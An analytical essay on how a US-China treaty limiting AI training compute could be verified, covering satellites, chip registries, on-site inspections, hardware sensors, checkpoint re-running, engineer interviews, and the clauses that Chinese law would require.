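Arms-control negotiators call a state's own methods of watching another from outside "national technical means". According to Koopmanschap and Barten's *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), satellites reliably detect data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Such sites are recognisable by their cooling towers, which few other buildings of that size have. Smaller sites are harder to identify, because a site with 1,000 chips uses the same kind of coolers as a hotel or hospital, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. The 10-megawatt figure rests on one open-source image classifier, which found every site above that threshold in its sample and missed every site below it. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites.

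Whether that is good enough depends on the treaty's limit. An H100 chip can in theory perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and training might use 40% of that. A cluster of 10,000 would then perform about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, and could repeat DeepSeek's V3 training run in about ten days. A cluster of 1,000, which satellites would probably miss, would take just over three months.

Treaty proposals set very different limits. *A Narrow Path* would ban training runs above 10²⁷ operations, which would take the 10,000-chip cluster about eight years. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would ban runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor clusters larger than 16 H100s, a threshold far below what satellites can detect.

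Foreigners would depend more on the host for electricity data than for satellite images. Transmission lines are visible from space, and spies might obtain grid data, but routine access to meter readings requires help from the electricity company, which in China is usually state-owned. Even accurate readings wouldn't show that a site is running AI, since a smelter or a cryptocurrency mine can also draw 10 megawatts day and night.

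Sales records can show whether chips are missing from a declaration. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, and attributes another 1.1 million to China as a whole. Koopmanschap and Barten think that after further work, about a million chips would remain unaccounted for worldwide.

Chip sales records provide a check independent of Beijing mainly for Nvidia's chips, because Nvidia and its main manufacturer keep their records outside China. Huawei keeps its sales records in China. Under the draft treaty, national authorities would see each chipmaker's full records and international inspectors would check samples, so Chinese officials would control the list from which inspectors drew Huawei's sample. As Chinese developers switch to domestic chips, foreign sales records will cover fewer of the chips they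 use.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) think governments could use satellites for this purpose and set up chip registries in less than a year.

### Letting inspectors choose

At a declared data centre, inspectors could pick chips at random from a registry and check that each one is there. Suppose a company has declared 20,000 chips but secretly moved 200 of them elsewhere. A random check of 300 chips has about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing:

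1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

With random checks, the host would no longer decide which chips inspectors saw, much as Chinese officials stopped deciding after the 2022 protocol which audit files American inspectors could read. But the host would still have to make private companies keep the registry and open their buildings. Inspectors also can't find undeclared data centres through random checks.

Cameras and guarded exits could then show whether any chips left between visits. This has a precedent in the INF Treaty, the 1987 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union that banned a class of missiles. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recount that thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

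*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now. Scher and Thiergart allow up to two years for joint monitoring of exits.

Inspectors could also direct a video walkthrough of the building. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates this method as relatively established and suggests that checks on exported chips could serve as a trial for a later AI agreement. Beijing would probably dislike that trial because the checks would be meant to enforce American export controls.

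### Equipment that both sides have examined

Inspectors could take measurements directly from the chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes sensors that record signals such as power use and temperature, and network taps that copy a random sample of the data passing between machines. Inspectors would compare the readings with the work the company had declared. If the chips had used more power than that work needed, someone might have been running something else on them.

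Neither government would accept a sealed device from the other, so Baker and colleagues suggest using one simple, published design in both countries. The host could scan the devices, take a random sample apart and physically limit how much data they sent out. The inspectorate would rely on casings that would reveal tampering, and would regularly examine some of them.

With these devices in place, officials could not change a company's logs without risking a mismatch with the readings. The host would still have to order companies to let outsiders attach equipment to their most valuable machines. The readings would also be imprecise. Scher and Thiergart point out that training software often repeats calculations to save memory, so a run declared at 10²⁵ operations might take 1.5 × 10²⁵. An inspectorate that allowed for this difference could overlook a second run half the size of the first.

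*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, estimates that focused work could produce and install such devices in as little as several months. Scher and Thiergart allow one to three years for sensors and two to five years for a FlexHEG, a more ambitious device that adds a secure processor and can disable a chip if someone tampers with it. According to Ansari, FlexHEGs still had no working prototype in April 2026. The number of devices could also cause delays, since precise measurements might require one for every chip, or millions worldwide.

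### Records that a company cannot rewrite

AI chips could keep their own records. A chip might count its operations, or use a secret key to sign a certificate of the code and data it had used. To remove a run from the record, officials would then have to defeat the chip's security as well as give the company an order.

But everyone would have to trust the chip's designer. The US would hesitate to rely on certificates from a Huawei chip, and China would hesitate to rely on those from an Nvidia chip. Baker and colleagues also doubt that current chips are secure enough. They cite an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities found during 2024 in security technologies made by Intel and its rival AMD.

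Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop chips that meter their own use, and that these chips would take another 4 years to become widespread. If work began now, they would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

Network equipment might produce a similar record sooner. Harack and colleagues describe devices that turn the traffic between machines into cryptographic commitments, short strings calculated from the data. A commitment doesn't reveal the data, but changing the data later would produce a different string. If the inspectorate collected the strings during the run, the company could not secretly replace its records afterwards, even if state security officers ordered it to. Inspectors would still have to check that all the traffic went through the devices. Harack and colleagues acknowledge that the cost and difficulty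 of doing this at scale are unclear.

### Re-running part of a training run

Inspectors could test a declared training run by repeating small parts of it. The developer would save copies of the model, called checkpoints, at regular intervals, along with the data and settings used. Inspectors would choose an interval, retrain from the earlier checkpoint and see whether the result was close to the later one. Invented records would probably fail this test. Scher and Thiergart also suggest that developers start each model from agreed random numbers, so that they can't present the last part of a long run as a separate small one.

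Checkpoints are among a developer's most valuable secrets, so the test needs a data centre that both sides trust. In Baker and colleagues' version, the foreign side supplies and operates the computers, while the host guards the outer room and controls what leaves. Inspectors might leave with only a "pass" or "fail" result.

Beijing would still have to make developers save and submit checkpoints. If the trusted data centre were in a neutral country, sending checkpoints there would also count as an export under Chinese law, and regulators might class the checkpoints as important data. Scher and Thiergart estimate that re-running would take one to five years to develop and the trusted data centre one to six.

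Baker and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute has already used related technology to run confidential safety tests with Anthropic. That was a cooperative pilot, whereas a treaty would have to withstand a government determined to cheat. Re-running can show only that a declared run is genuine, so inspectors would also need sensors or network records to look for undeclared runs.

### Protected interviews

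Engineers may know about a training run that doesn't appear in any record. Scher and Thiergart propose interviewing them in neutral places, with guarantees of privacy and safety, and offering asylum to whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues suggest regular meetings between inspectors and staff, which would make it harder for an employer to keep a potential whistleblower away.

Interviewing engineers in private keeps officials out of the room, but the state could still punish the engineers when they return home. The host would also have to let staff travel and release them from the National Intelligence Law's duty of secrecy. Scher and Thiergart estimate that governments could arrange interviews in less than a year. Baker and colleagues consider the effectiveness of interviews unclear because it depends on whether people involved in a violation can lie without being caught.

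### How much independence the methods add

| Arrangement | What the host could no longer easily do | What the host would still have to do | Estimated time until ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | Hide very large data centres | Nothing | Under 1 year |
| Chip sales records | Understate its stock of foreign chips | Provide records of domestic chips | Under 1 year for a registry |
| Inspector-chosen chips | Choose what inspectors see | Open buildings and make companies keep registries | Now; up to 2 years for exit monitoring |
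| Jointly examined devices | Change logs without a mismatch | Make companies install them | Several months to 5 years |
| Records made by chips | Rewrite records later | Make companies use approved chips | 18 months to 4 years, plus 4 to spread |
| Re-running | Invent or misdescribe a run | Make developers save and submit checkpoints | 1–6 years, including the data centre |
| Interviews | Listen in | Let staff talk and travel | Under 1 year |

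Baker and colleagues group their methods into six layers: chip security features, network taps, sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. They think each layer, if fully developed, could verify compliance by itself. They also call the layers largely independent, though in China this is truer of the technical methods than the human ones. The same threat of prosecution could silence both whistleblowers and interviewees, so using both methods might lower a rival's estimate of the chance of a hidden run barely more than using one, as in the worked example of five correlated sources.

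Harack and colleagues judge that governments could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. An agreement signed before then would have to rely mainly on satellites, chip counts and interviews.

### The trade-off as Beijing might see it

Harack and colleagues call the central political problem the transparency-security trade-off, meaning that a state may believe the openness needed to prove its compliance makes it less secure. An inspection might expose possible military targets and smuggled chips, or reveal how far a Chinese developer was behind or ahead of its American rivals. Monitoring equipment adds the risk of espionage or sabotage.

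Chinese regulators have already objected to foreign hardware on these grounds. On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export controls. The US government had agreed only weeks earlier to let Nvidia resume selling it. The CAC cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips, and claims by unnamed American experts that Nvidia had mature technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and the CAC published no technical evidence of any.

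In August 2025 Reuters reported that US authorities had secretly placed trackers in some shipments of AI servers to catch smugglers. This shows that Chinese concern about hidden American monitoring had some basis. It doesn't support the claim about the H20, because the trackers were separate from the chips.

The summons is imperfect evidence of distrust, because Beijing also wanted companies to buy Huawei's chips and was in trade talks with Washington. But the CAC did publicly object to location tracking and remote shutdown, both of which researchers have proposed for AI treaties. Ansari thinks many states would refuse to give anyone else the power to disable their chips. A treaty that China might accept would probably have to limit foreign-designed hardware to detecting violations.

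The H20 dispute is also a reason to prefer external devices to chip-based records. Harack and colleagues note that nobody can verify the entire structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. A power sensor doesn't need the most advanced manufacturing, so the two countries could build it together on an older production line. Given its treatment of Huawei, the US government would want the same precautions before allowing Chinese-made devices into American data centres.

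Some measures would make openness less risky for China. Harack and colleagues advise keeping AI facilities away from sensitive military equipment, so that inspectors have no reason to go near it. They also suggest delaying some checks until the information is less sensitive, though a long delay would give a country more time to cheat.

### What earlier treaties offer as precedent

Many arms agreements have weak checks or none. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), which studies nuclear disarmament at Uppsala University in Sweden, examined 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that 40% of the weapons they regulate have no oversight. The centre's database describes 99 verification mechanisms in treaties from 1959 to 2015. Andersson Sundén and colleagues count 33 treaties in this set, while *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, counts 31.

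In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other under 58 of the 61 mechanisms. In treaties with more parties, international bodies carried out the inspections under almost half of the mechanisms. A US-China agreement that followed precedent would therefore send American officials into Chinese data centres. This would make the inspectors more likely to count as foreign law enforcement under Chinese law, in which case their requests for data would need official approval.

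All ten clauses that forbid interference with national technical means come from two-party treaties, as do all seven bans on concealment. An AI treaty could forbid either side from disguising large data centres or hiding their cooling equipment. Such a clause would put little burden on China for data centres it had already declared, and it would make any attempt at concealment a violation in itself.

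Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Quantify*, used the centre's data to score 31 agreements on the strength of their verification. START I, the 1991 nuclear treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, scored highest, at 58.7 out of 100. The Biological Weapons Convention, which has no agreed system for verifying compliance, scored 18.8. The team attributes the high scores of the US-Soviet treaties to the two rivals having equal reason and ability to demand inspections. It recommends prioritising depth of access and automatic triggers for inspections. But its scores depend partly on weights it chose itself, and they don't measure how often verification caught cheating.

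### Clauses that Chinese law would make necessary

The centre's published counts don't cover implementing legislation, secrecy clearance, staff protection or penalties for refusal. Individual agreements offer precedents for some of these.

A treaty should not take effect until each side has passed implementing legislation. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires such legislation, but did not require it before the treaty took effect. China's law would need to let the ministry hosting the inspectors demand training records for treaty purposes, without calling each request a national security matter. It would also have to make developers register their chips and keep training logs for longer than the six months that the Cybersecurity Law requires for network logs. The penalty for having no logs should be at least as high as the penalty for an undeclared run, so that a developer can't benefit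 from missing records, as Pinduoduo may have done.

The same legislation should give advance clearance for a fixed list of evidence, such as chip numbers, power readings and training logs. The clearance would have to cover all the rules on secrecy, espionage and giving data to foreigners, so that an engineer could follow one written rule. In return, the treaty should forbid inspectors from passing what they learn to export-control officials or prosecutors. If a log concerned a military customer, the host could offer another test, such as re-running part of the job in the trusted data centre.

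**Deadlines** for access would have to be shorter than in nuclear agreements. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran allowed up to 24 days to settle a dispute over access to a suspicious site. In that time, 100,000 H100s could perform about 8 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly 25 times the computation used to train DeepSeek V3. For a challenge inspection, the Chemical Weapons Convention requires access within 108 hours of the inspectors' arrival in the country. An AI treaty could require companies to freeze their records and send cryptographic commitments to those records within a day, then allow a few more days for release. The commitments would stop anyone from secretly changing the records while ministries discussed what to release.

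Inspections could also begin automatically if power readings didn't match the declared work. Andersson Sundén and colleagues favour such triggers because no government would have to accuse another. Sensors will sometimes be wrong, so the first step should be to ask the host for an explanation.

**Protection for staff** would be the hardest promise to enforce. In 2002 the UN Security Council gave weapons inspectors the right to interview Iraqis in private and to take them and their families abroad. By early March 2003, inspectors had asked 38 people for private interviews and only 10 had agreed to the inspectors' terms, even though Iraq was under threat of invasion. China would be very unlikely to accept an asylum clause. It might accept interviews without officials present, a written exemption from secrecy duties for treaty questions, and random selection of interviewees, so that nobody appeared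 to have volunteered. Inspectors could ask to meet the same people again a year later, which would at least show whether any had disappeared from their jobs.

The treaty should also say what happens if a state refuses an inspection. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors could presume that a state that refuses to cooperate is hiding a violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation. To let states protect real secrets, the presumption could apply only if the host refused access and offered no adequate alternative by the deadline. It would have to apply equally whether the Chinese or the American government cited national security, since both countries' laws contain national security exceptions.

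A presumption of guilt must carry a penalty. Under the Iran deal, any one of the participating states could start a process that restored UN sanctions unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used this process in 2025, but China and Russia rejected the result as unlawful. A similar threat would be hard to create in an AI treaty because China could veto any new Security Council resolution against it. A more believable penalty would let the other side suspend its own limits, in stages, until inspectors got in. That would give Beijing a reason to order a reluctant company to let them in, but only if Beijing preferred the treaty's limits to an unrestricted race.
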